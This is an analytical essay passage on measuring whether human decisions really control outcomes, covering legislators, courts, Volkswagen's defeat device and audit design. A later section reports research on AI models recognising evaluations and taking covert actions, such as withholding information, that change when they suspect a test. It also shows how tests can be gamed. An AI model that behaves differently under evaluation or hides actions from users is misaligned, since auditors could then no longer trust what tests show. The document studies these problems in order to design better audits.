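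### Telling legislators what their constituents think

Legislators may vote against their constituents' wishes because they disagree with them, or because they don't know what those wishes are. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) tested whether ignorance was part of the reason. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008. Before the vote, they gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

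The experiment followed the information as far as legislators' votes. It doesn't show whether any law changed, because a bill's outcome can stay the same even if several members switch sides.

Legislators may also have shared the survey results, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the data to allow for this and estimated that the total effect was nearly twice as large. Two years later, Coppock published a correction reporting that a coding error had made the results incorrect, so that estimate is unreliable.

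Other experiments have been less encouraging. Kalla and Porter (2021) offered US legislators access to data on their constituents' opinions, but only about one in ten looked at it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with lobbyists who approached randomly chosen US state legislators, and found no detectable effect in any of their experiments.

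These results don't directly contradict Butler and Nickerson's. The New Mexico survey concerned specific proposals that legislators were about to vote on, whereas Kalla and Porter offered general data and tested whether it corrected legislators' beliefs. The lobbying experiments tested the effect of one more contact from an interest group, which legislators may discount because they already hear from many such groups. One more meeting could have no effect even if years of lobbying had shaped a legislator's views.

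### What a null result can mean

Legislatures are small, so an experiment in one can easily miss a real effect. New Mexico's House of Representatives has 70 members. Suppose researchers gave half the members of a chamber that size information about their constituents' opinions, and about half of all members would vote with their constituents anyway. The information would have to change that share by about 33 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Finding no effect would be only weak evidence against an effect of 10 points, which could decide many close votes.

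Small experiments can also overestimate the effects they detect. In the same chamber, a difference would have to be about 23 points or more to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 10 points, any significant positive result would be more than double that. Butler and Nickerson's finding is good evidence that information can change votes, but the size of the effect in one legislature over one summer is much less certain.

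Effects are even harder to detect when legislators already agree with their constituents. Suppose information about public opinion changes the votes of half of the legislators who would otherwise have voted against their constituents. If half of all legislators would have voted against their constituents, the share voting with them rises from 50% to 75%, and researchers need about 55 legislators in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. If only a tenth would have, the share rises from 90% to 95%, and researchers need about 430 in each group. A small experiment would probably detect an effect only in the first case, even though legislators who disagree with their constituents are equally responsive in both.

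If informing legislators of local opinion doesn't change their votes, they may be ignoring it or may already agree with it. Researchers can help distinguish the two by measuring baseline disagreement, the share of legislators in the control group who vote against local opinion. If 40% do and a large experiment finds that the information changes nobody's vote, the legislators are probably ignoring it. If only 3% do, the experiment would have had little chance of finding an effect.

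Researchers should also record how many legislators read the material. If one in ten reads it, and it changes the votes of half of those who do, the overall effect is only 5 percentage points. To help citizens, someone would then have to get more legislators to read it, for instance by presenting the results in person shortly before a vote. If most legislators had read it and still voted as before, better delivery would not help, and voters who wanted a different decision would have to elect different legislators.

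## Responsiveness measured from polls, elections and chance events

*Responsiveness* is how far a government's actions change when the preferences of the people it answers to change. Researchers can tell a few dozen legislators what their constituents think, but they can't randomly assign opinions to a whole country, so they usually measure responsiveness by comparing opinion polls with later policy. Dahl's chameleon is a problem here too, because a group's wishes can match policy without having affected it. Natural experiments, in which chance or an accident changed who held office or who decided a case, can give better evidence.

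### Polls and policy in the United States

The best-known comparison is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). It uses 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in US policy. The proposed change happened within four years in 588 cases (33%).

The surveys recorded income in different ways, so Gilens used the answers to estimate support at fixed points on the income scale. People at the 50th percentile stand for average citizens and people at the 90th for economic elites. The researchers also coded how strongly 43 powerful interest groups favoured or opposed each change, and combined their positions into one index:

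alignment = ln(*F* + 1) − ln(*O* + 1)

*F* is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and *O* is the same sum for the opponents. The logarithms make each additional group count for less than the one before. If no groups are opposed, the first four strong supporters raise the index by 1.6 and the next four by 0.6.

Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, reprints the main estimates. A higher number means that support from that group goes with a higher chance of change:

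| Preferences of | Considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences alone predict policy fairly well, but among proposals with the same support from elites and interest groups, more support from average citizens made almost no difference to whether they were adopted. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and that they get the policies they favour mainly because elites want them too. But all three factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

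### Counting who won

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data and found that majorities of the affluent and middle-income groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Branham and colleagues see little sign that the rich dominate. Some of the policies the affluent won were liberal, such as access to the abortion pill RU-486.

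Counting victories is a poor way to measure influence, however, because most proposals fail whoever opposes them. In 67 of its 87 victories, the middle opposed a change that then didn't happen, and it would have won many of these even if policymakers had ignored it completely. Comparing how often proposals passed with and without each group's support is more informative:

| Majority in favour | Proposals | Adopted within four years |
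|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 616 | 23% |
| Middle only | 78 | 26% |
| Affluent only | 107 | 37% |
| Both groups | 978 | about 39% |

The first rate comes from Bashir, the next two come from Branham and colleagues, and the last is calculated from the total of 588 adopted proposals. The adoption rate is about 14 percentage points higher when most affluent people support a proposal, whether or not most middle-income people agree. It is only 2 or 3 points higher when most middle-income people support it.

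This pattern fits Gilens and Page's conclusion better than the count of victories does. But it depends on 185 disagreements, so the true figure for the middle could plausibly be about 10 points higher or lower. The pattern is also still a correlation, so proposals the affluent like may pass more often because business lobbies or party leaders like them too.

### Why the data can't separate the groups

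Support among average citizens and support among affluent citizens have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means that they always move together. Gilens and Page attributed part of this to survey errors that affected both groups alike, and correcting for these errors reduced the correlation to 0.78.

Bashir suspected that their method would still miss real influence. He simulated a world in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as elites, and the method estimated citizens' influence at nearly zero in over 20% of his datasets, largely because of two flaws in the simulation. He generated about 50,000 datasets and kept only the 5% or so that resembled the real one in certain ways, and in these the link between average citizens' wishes and policy was unusually weak. The way he converted results into yes-or-no outcomes weakened that link further. Without those two steps, the method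 gives a near-zero estimate less than 1% of the time. A high correlation between the wishes of citizens and elites makes the estimates less precise, but it doesn't push them towards zero.

*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, May 2026) makes a more damaging criticism. It re-examines an earlier analysis in which Gilens kept only the proposals on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. This restriction can produce Simpson's paradox, even though it seems sensible because only disagreements can reveal whom policymakers follow. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern holds within each of two sets of cases but disappears or reverses in the combined data.

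Invented figures for four proposals show how this works:

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (affluent keener) | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B (affluent keener) | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C (poor keener) | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D (poor keener) | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Support among the poor rises by 20 points from A to B and again from C to D, and each time the chance of adoption rises by 10 points. But across all four proposals, the chance averages 40% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour, so an analyst who combined them would conclude that policymakers ignore the poor.

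At least three rules would produce exactly these figures. Policymakers may respond only to the affluent, so that the chance is 15% plus half the affluent's support. They may respond equally to both groups, while proposals that the affluent like more get a 10-point bonus for some other reason, such as help from lobbyists. Or they may respond only to the poor, while the same proposals get a 20-point bonus. No amount of data with this pattern could show which rule is right.

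Enns found much the same in the real data. Gilens's method gave estimates of 0.02 for people at the 10th income percentile and 0.46 for those at the 90th. Once Enns allowed for the bonus, the estimates were 0.33 and 0.31. But in his simulations, his own corrections also gave both groups similar estimates when policymakers responded to only one of them. He therefore concludes that the data can't show which group policymakers follow. He also argues that Gilens and Page's main analysis is too sensitive to their correction for survey errors to settle the matter.

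The data are better suited to studying the public as a whole, whose views differ greatly from those of interest groups. Enns found that public support strongly predicted policy even after he accounted for the positions of business and mass-membership groups. This is evidence that the government does not ignore public opinion, but politicians may have persuaded the public to support policies they had already planned.

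In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires …"?* (2026), an exchange with Enns, Gelman asks whether this changes the political conclusions much, since rich people still seem to have more influence. Enns replies that many readers took the claim of zero influence literally. Both agree that the surveys can't measure the influence of the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) argues that very rich campaign donors and corporate lobbyists have the most influence, and these surveys can't identify them as a group.

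### Getting the right policy by coincidence

Enns found in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that even where middle-income and affluent people differ, policy ends up about where it would if policymakers followed the middle and ignored the affluent. The proposals that the middle likes most are usually also the ones the affluent like most. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that a match between people's wishes and policy is different from influence over policy.

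Both can be right, because a group can often get its way without having any influence. Suppose a government always does what the affluent want, and the affluent agree with the middle on 90% of proposals. The middle then gets its way 90% of the time. If the affluent change their minds and agree with the middle on only half of proposals, the middle's success rate falls to 50%, even though its own views and the election procedures haven't changed. The earlier 90% rate would not have revealed this risk, because success rates measure influence only if something else, such as a lottery, makes the groups want different things.

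### Slow responses in the states

*Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2018) tracks the US states from 1936 to 2014 using surveys and policy records. States whose residents held more liberal views went on to make their policies more liberal, especially on social issues. Large policy shifts built up from small ones over many years.

If a state closes 5% of the remaining gap between its policy and public opinion each year, it will have closed 19% of the original gap after four years and 64% after 20. A study that stopped after four years, as Gilens and Page's did, would miss most of the response.

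Because opinion changed before policy did, policy is unlikely to have caused the change in opinion. But something else, such as economic growth or migration, could have changed opinion first and policy later. Caughey and Warshaw also found that changes in which party governed accounted for only a fraction of policy's response to opinion. Much of the response seems to have come from politicians already in office adapting to public opinion.

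### Close elections

Elections can give voters influence in two ways. Politicians may change their positions to win votes, or they may keep their positions while voters choose between them. In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) used close elections to the US House of Representatives to separate the two.

A district where the Democrat got 50.1% of the vote should closely resemble one where she got 49.9%, so the winner of a very close election is almost random. Because incumbents have an advantage, Democrats were 48 percentage points more likely to win the next election in districts they had narrowly won than in those they had narrowly lost.

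If competition forces candidates to compromise, Republicans in the first kind of district should move to the left, because they face a stronger opponent. Democrats there should feel less need to move to the right. Lee and colleagues looked for this in members' voting records, which a liberal campaign group scores from 0 to 100. In close districts, Democrats scored about 48 points higher than Republicans. If members never compromised, the narrow victory should raise the average score after the next election only by making a Democratic win more likely:

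0.48 × 48 ≈ 23 points

The actual rise was about 21 points, which left no effect to attribute to compromise, and the small shortfall could be due to chance. Voters in these districts had a large effect on how their representative voted, but only by choosing between two positions that were far apart, so someone who wanted a policy halfway between them had no way to get it.

The House study tested how members react to a stronger opposing party within about two years, while Caughey and Warshaw found that state politicians adapt to changes over decades in what voters want. This difference may explain why the findings seem to conflict. The coin-toss assumption is questionable. Caughey and Sekhon (2011) found that the winners of very close House elections tended to have more money and experience than the losers, which suggests that something besides luck decided some of these contests.

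### Village councils led by women

Since the 1990s, Indian law has reserved a third of village council head posts for women. Officials chose the reserved councils by rotation or lot, so these should otherwise have resembled the other councils. Many people suspected that the women would often be figureheads for their husbands. Council records couldn't show whether they were, because a figurehead signs the same documents as a real leader.

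In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) examined 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. They recorded which problems men and women complained about, then compared what councils built when the leader's seat was reserved for a woman and when it was not. Women in both states cared more than men about drinking water, and reserved councils invested more in it. In West Bengal, reserved councils built or repaired about 24 water facilities on average, compared with about 15 for other councils.

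The results for roads are especially convincing. Reserved councils invested more in roads in West Bengal, where roads were among women's main concerns, and less in Rajasthan, where men complained about roads more than women did. If the women had been figureheads for their husbands, their councils would not have followed women's priorities in both states.

The women who held the posts reserved by lottery also tended to have less education and political experience than other council heads, so the comparison measures the effect of reserving the post, not of sex alone. It also shows that leaders had some freedom to follow their own priorities. If competition for votes had forced every leader to do what the typical villager wanted, reserving the post would have made little difference.

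### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, applied the same idea to heads of government. Countries often replace leaders because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth under a new leader may have nothing to do with her. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths is probably unrelated to the economy.

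They tested whether growth changed more around these leaders' deaths, in either direction, than it normally does from one period to another. They couldn't rely on the average change, because a good leader's death may reduce growth and a bad leader's death may increase it, so the two effects could cancel out even if every leader mattered. Growth did change more than normal, but mainly in autocracies. They found no clear effect in democracies.

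Democratic leaders may still have influence, since they may affect many things other than growth, and a few dozen deaths are too few to detect small effects. But the result fits the idea that courts, legislatures and elections limit what one person can do. A fall in one official's influence may therefore be good for everybody else. Whether human control falls overall depends on whether that influence has passed to other people or to nobody.

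### The luck of the judge

Courts that assign cases at random provide a natural experiment. If judges at the same court get about the same mix of cases, large differences in their decisions must come from the judges. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared US immigration judges who decide whether people can stay as refugees. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

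If the two judges had the same mix of cases, at least 83% of applicants would have got a different decision from the other judge. The gap between the judges' grant rates gives only a minimum, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. If one judge grants 30% of claims and another 50%, they would disagree on at least 20% of cases, and on as many as 80% if they would never grant the same claim.

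Some differences between judges' grant rates arise by chance. If two judges with identical standards each decide 50 cases and grant about 40% on average, their rates will differ by more than 19 percentage points about one time in 20. With 1,000 cases each, that margin shrinks to about 4 points. Researchers therefore have to subtract the differences that chance would produce before they attribute the rest to the judges.

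US federal sentencing shows how a rule can change the differences between judges. Guidelines that took effect in 1987 required judges to choose a sentence from a narrow range based on the crime and the offender's record. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 4.9 months just before the guidelines to 3.9 months in the years after. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005). Using data on almost 400,000 defendants, Yang (2014) found in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* that the differences between judges then doubled.

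Judges therefore mattered more once the guidelines were no longer binding. But the old rule still had some effect. Yang found that judges who joined the bench after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the binding version. The experienced judges had perhaps come to see the guideline range as the normal sentence.

### If the differences disappear

Suppose an immigration court introduces software that recommends whether to grant asylum. Before the change, one judge grants 30% of claims and another grants 60%, but a year later both grant 45%. If the court still assigns cases at random, an applicant's overall chance no longer depends on which of the two hears the case. One explanation is that both judges now accept whatever the software recommends.

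But the judges may have come to agree. The software might have given both of them reliable reports on the applicants' home countries, or the court might have trained them to apply the same standard. They could also be granting the same share of applications while still disagreeing about many of the applicants. Or the court may have put pressure on judges with unusual grant rates, in which case the software did not cause the change.

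The court could narrow down the explanations by withholding the recommendation in a random tenth of cases, as the Dane County trial did in half of its hearings. If the judges went back to granting 30% and 60% in those cases, the recommendation must be making their rates match. The judges might be copying it or learning from it, so the court would also need test files in which the facts change but the recommendation stays the same. Judges who still assess the cases would change their decisions.

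If both judges granted 45% even without the recommendation, they might share a standard, or they might have learned to predict the software's answer. The sentencing results suggest that such habits can last. The court could test for this by comparing these judges with new ones who have never used the software.

Large differences between judges don't prove that they review cases well either. Two judges who ignored the files and granted claims at random, one at 30% and the other at 60%, would differ just as much as before the software arrived. Applicants would have good reason to welcome a tool that reduced this kind of influence. A court that wanted to preserve human control should check that its judges' decisions change with the facts, rather than aim for large differences between judges.

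Grant rates also can't show whether a judge can still stop a deportation by rejecting a recommendation. That depends on the execution step, which needs a separate test.

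## Whether responsiveness is harder to fake than records

An institution can forge a record for a few cents. Faking the effect of a human decision seems to cost much more, but the actual cost depends on whether the institution can tell when someone is measuring it, and on what it controls besides the outcome.

### The argument from cost

Suppose the managers of the benefits agency trust their software and want to ignore the officials who review it. They can fake a record of review just by having the system write "reviewed" in every file, but to fake an effect they have to pay the claimants whom the officials want to pay, at least in the cases an auditor is watching. If they can't tell which cases those are, they have to do this in every case, and the officials' decisions then have a real effect.

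Economists call the general idea costly signalling. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that employers can learn something about an applicant from her degree even if she learned nothing at university, as long as less able people find a degree harder to get. A signal is informative if it is harder to send for those who lack the quality it signals. Signatures are equally easy for responsive and unresponsive agencies to produce, but an unresponsive agency has to give up what it wanted to carry out officials' decisions, and a responsive one gives up nothing extra.

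*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming a measure from improving what it is meant to measure. In its model, a person knows the rule used to judge her and makes whichever change brings her the greatest net benefit. One example is a company that hires software engineers partly based on their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule will raise both their score and their skill, which the paper calls improvement. If skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more, applicants can game the rule by contributing more without becoming more skilled.

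For the benefits agency, the equivalent of skill is how far payments follow officials' decisions. Extra log entries raise the agency's score without affecting payments. An auditor can measure the effect of decisions directly by reversing them in a random sample of real cases and watching the payments. The agency can do better on this test only by changing real payments.

Some records can still be useful. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the score depends only on a feature that has no effect on the quality being measured, but people improve anyway because changing the feature and the quality together takes less effort than changing the feature alone. A record could work the same way if it were hard to forge. If the agency had to produce a confirmation from each claimant's own bank, the easiest way to collect thousands of them would be to pay the claimants.

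The argument also depends on a penalty, because without one a secret test can reveal that an agency ignores its officials but gives it no reason to stop. If 1% of cases are tests and each failed test costs the agency $1 million, ignoring a decision costs it $10,000 on average. An agency that cares only about money would then honour any decision that costs less than $10,000 to carry out and ignore the rest.

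### What recognition does to the result

Let *q* be the test recognition rate, and let *r* be the rate at which the institution honours decisions it believes to be real. If it honours every test it recognises, the auditor will measure

measured rate = *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*

An agency that honours only 10% of real decisions, but recognises half of the tests and honours all of those, will appear to honour 55%. If it recognised only 5% of the tests, about the rate at which Houston's analysts spotted blind cases, it would appear to honour 14.5%, close to the true 10%.

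An auditor who knows *q*, the share of his tests that the agency recognised, can correct for it. If the measured rate is 80% and *q* is 50%, the real rate is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60%. If *q* may have been 80%, the real rate could be zero. A high measured rate is therefore useful only if the auditor can show that *q* was well below it.

An institution that looks for tests will also mistake some real cases for tests and honour those too. If it does this in a share *p* of real cases, the test overstates the real rate by (*q* − *p*)(1 − *r*). The overstatement disappears when *q* equals *p*, that is, when the institution can't tell tests from real cases.

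### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years by detecting when they were being tested. In 2006, the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, those involved realised that they couldn't meet the limits with an engine that enough Americans would buy, so they decided to cheat with software.

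Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill, using public driving patterns. Volkswagen's software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When these matched a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. It said 11 million cars worldwide had the software, as Daly and Krisher of the Associated Press reported in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (2015).

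Around 2012, parts in some of the cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only after detecting a test, and they used the steering wheel angle to make detection more reliable. They also installed the change in customers' existing cars, and told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

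By then, researchers at West Virginia University had measured the cars' emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hoped to show European lawmakers that low diesel emissions were feasible. It paid the university about $69,000 to test three cars, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). In 2013 the team drove the cars through ordinary Californian traffic with portable measuring equipment. Of the two Volkswagens, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). In a California regulator's laboratory, both had emitted about half the limit or less.

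When regulators asked about the discrepancy, Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months blaming innocent technical problems in the test results and presentations they supplied. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. It later agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of settlements worth $15.7 billion. In 1974 it had settled an earlier US case over defeat devices (equipment that switches off pollution controls outside tests) for $120,000, according to Carder and colleagues.

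The case weakens the argument that effects take more work to fake than records. Engineers wrote the software once, and each further car passed the test with almost no extra effort. A predictable test can make an effect as easy to fake as a signature. But outsiders could still measure the exhaust, and they needed only a few cars and some portable equipment to expose a difference that nobody could have found by rereading the laboratory certificates.

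The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded by making its tests less predictable. In a letter to manufacturers, the EPA (2015) announced that it might test any car under conditions that drivers could reasonably encounter in normal use. Carder and colleagues also suggested "surprise" driving patterns that regulators would refresh periodically.

A gap between test results and normal use doesn't show who is to blame. In July 2026 England's High Court ruled on 20 sample vehicles, none of them Volkswagens, in litigation that covers about 1.6 million claims against most of the world's major carmakers. The claimants argued that emissions should barely differ between the test and the road. According to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026), the judge instead required proof that a device had an intentional or impermissible purpose of making the car behave differently when it detected the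 test. She found no such device in the sampled Fords, Renaults or Nissans, but made some findings against Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën. Appeals are likely.

Cold weather or a steep hill can raise emissions without any cheating, so the court had a reason to ask about purpose. But an outsider can measure a gap between test and ordinary conditions much more easily than prove an intention. Rules for the benefits agency should therefore limit the gap, whatever its cause. For instance, they could require the agency to carry out corrections in ordinary cases nearly as often as in test cases.

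### AI models that recognise evaluations

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise each test, but many AI models can tell evaluations from ordinary use without being programmed to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations (413) and which from real use (333). They report the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors.

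Recognition at this level is far from perfect, which limits its value for cheating. Suppose the benefits agency's managers used equally accurate software to look for an auditor's test files and wanted to catch 95% of them. If the scores for test files and real files follow bell curves of equal width, software with an AUROC of 0.89 would also flag about 46% of the real files. To be safe, the managers would have to honour the officials' decisions in every flagged file. The auditor would measure a rate of at least 95% when the true rate might be only 46%. The test would still be badly misleading, but trying to fake it would have forced the agency to honour nearly half of its officials' decisions. With an AUROC of 0.76, the agency would have to honour about 74%.

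Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, but models may not think about tests unprompted, or may not act on a suspicion that they are being tested. The best evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour comes from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, described in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). The study, a collaboration between the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined covert actions such as withholding information from users. Reasoning about being in a test could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation.

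Later results are mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation and in 39% of the others. But suspicion didn't always lead to caution. In one episode, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that refusal was the desired response but concluded that pouring a liquid probably was, and the model had the robot pour it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research that compared how often 25 models complied with requests under two conditions and found a gap of more than 1% in only 5 of them. A model may even behave worse than usual if it treats its surroundings as simulated and its actions as harmless.

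*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The paper also cites a finding that when models state that they are being tested, their behaviour changes little.

To estimate the problem, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the developer's model says it is being tested, first in evaluations and then in real traffic. This is sensible because the overstatement depends on the difference between *q* and *p*. But the comparison counts only suspicions the model writes down, and the report acknowledges that silence doesn't prove the model is unaware. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could tell test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activity.

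When AI systems carry out people's decisions, an audit could overstate how much control those people have, even if nobody meant to deceive the auditor. This could happen at the benefits agency if its software behaved differently in tests than in normal use.

### Real decisions as tests

The surest way to hide a test is to use a real decision. If an auditor picks real cases by lottery and changes the official's decision before it reaches the payment system, nobody can spot the test by noticing an invented claimant or an odd-looking file. In the formula, *q* equals *p* as long as nobody learns the result of the lottery.

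The difficulty is that the test affects real people. An auditor who reversed the approval of a benefit to see what happened would wrong a claimant who was entitled to it, even if he repaid the money later. Real decisions are easiest to randomise when the choice is close. Suppose the agency has 100 hardship grants and its officials rank the applicants. If they can find no good reason to prefer any of the 20 people in places 91 to 110, a lottery among them could award the last ten grants. The agency records the winners as the officials' choice, and the auditor checks whether they get the money.

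None of the 20 has a stronger claim than the others, so the lottery treats them at least as fairly as a forced ranking. Some applicants might object that nobody asked them to take part in an experiment, or that an official owes them reasons, which a lottery can't provide. The agency can partly answer both objections by publishing the rule in advance and having independent officials confirm which cases are close. Publishing the rule wouldn't spoil the test, because nobody could predict who would win.

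Alternatively, the auditor could change decisions only in the claimants' favour. Turning 60 borderline refusals into approvals worth $3,000 each would cost $180,000, and no claimant would lose anything. But this would test only whether the agency pays when an official tells it to, not whether it stops paying when she tells it to.

Close cases are limited evidence because managers who know that only these cases enter the lottery could honour officials' decisions in them and ignore decisions in clear ones. Managers may also not mind which of two similar applicants is paid, but strongly resist a decision to stop using the software.

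Existing lotteries avoid most of the ethical problem because people accepted them for other reasons. Courts assign judges at random and India reserved council posts by lot, which let researchers measure influence without changing how anyone was treated. But few institutions use a lottery for the decisions that matter most to them.

An outside body should run the lottery and keep the list of selected cases secret until the outcomes are in. *Strategic Classification* (2015) notes that organisations often keep their decision rules secret for fear that people will game them, which makes the rules hard for the public to check. With a lottery, the rule can be public and only the draw has to stay secret. The outside body could still leak the list, especially if it depends on the institution for money or future contracts.

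### Small decisions honoured, large ones ignored

An institution that can't recognise tests can still see how much each decision matters. Say officials correct 1,000 refusals, of which 980 are worth $500 each and 20 are worth $100,000 each. If the agency pays all the small ones and none of the large ones, it has carried out 98% of the corrections but paid only about 20% of the money owed.

If the auditor tests a random 1% of decisions, there is an 82% chance that his sample includes none of the 20 large ones. He should test large decisions more often and report results by value as well as by number. If the penalty for a failed test is $1 million, he would have to test more than 10% of the $100,000 corrections to make ignoring them more expensive than paying.

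Money is only a rough guide to what an institution wants to protect. A $50 correction could matter a great deal to the agency if it set a precedent for a million other claims. The auditor could ask officials and claimants' lawyers which decisions the agency would most dislike, and sample those heavily. But he will still have almost nothing to sample if the agency cares most about a kind of decision that comes up once in ten years.

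### Choosing between approved options

An institution can honour every decision people make and still keep control by choosing what they decide about. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), written partly in reply to Dahl, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who study only open decisions miss the power to keep an issue from coming up at all. Moon and Boudreaux's model includes a modern version of this power, agenda control by AI.

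Suppose software drafts three budgets and a minister chooses one. The government adopts whichever she picks, so a test of the execution step finds that her influence is 1. But if all three budgets protect the same programme, she has no influence over that programme, and switching between the budgets would not reveal her lack of influence.

An auditor could find out what the software leaves out by having an independent team draw up extra options for a random sample of decisions. If the minister chose an added option in 20 of 50 decisions, the software had left out something she preferred about 40% of the time (the true figure could plausibly be between 28% and 54%). The auditor could also submit options through the normal channels and record how many reach her.

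The independent team would have its own blind spots and couldn't list every possible budget. A minister who has relied on the software for years may also reject unfamiliar options because she can't judge them. If she never picks an added option, the auditor has only weak evidence that the original list was complete.

### Changing people's minds first

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes argued that the most effective use of power may be to shape what people want, so that no conflict appears. Suppose someone persuades an official to refuse a claim, and the agency refuses it because of her decision. A test that reverses her decision would again find that she has full influence, even though someone else chose the outcome.

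AI may make this much easier. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could prepare in advance and earned more if they did well. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

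The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the models had to write replies of human length at human speed, they did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

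Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months and found that the effect of AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about people's long-term opinions, but less so about decisions made on a particular day, such as an official signing a refusal or a voter casting a ballot. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers increased it by about 7. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later, but participants had already given the money.

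An auditor could measure such influence by withholding the AI adviser from some officials at random, as the Dane County trial withheld its recommendation. In practice cases, the auditor could also randomly assign which side the adviser argues for. If officials tend to adopt whichever side it argues, the person who gives it instructions has much of the control. An agency could reduce this influence by limiting the length and speed of the adviser's messages, since such limits removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters.

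These experiments need a group that the adviser hasn't influenced, and there may be no such group if everybody has used similar software for years. A changed decision also doesn't prove manipulation, since an official should change her mind when an adviser tells her about a medical report she overlooked. The auditor would have to check whether the claims that persuaded her were true and whether anyone had hidden opposing arguments, which takes far more judgment than recording a payment.

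### Effects that don't last

The agency could also honour a correction while the auditor is watching and reverse it later, for example by paying a claimant in March and demanding the money back in September. If it reversed 5% of the remaining corrections each month, an auditor would find 95% of them still in place after one month but only 54% after a year. Volkswagen did something similar when it updated cars it had already sold so that the pollution controls would switch off sooner.

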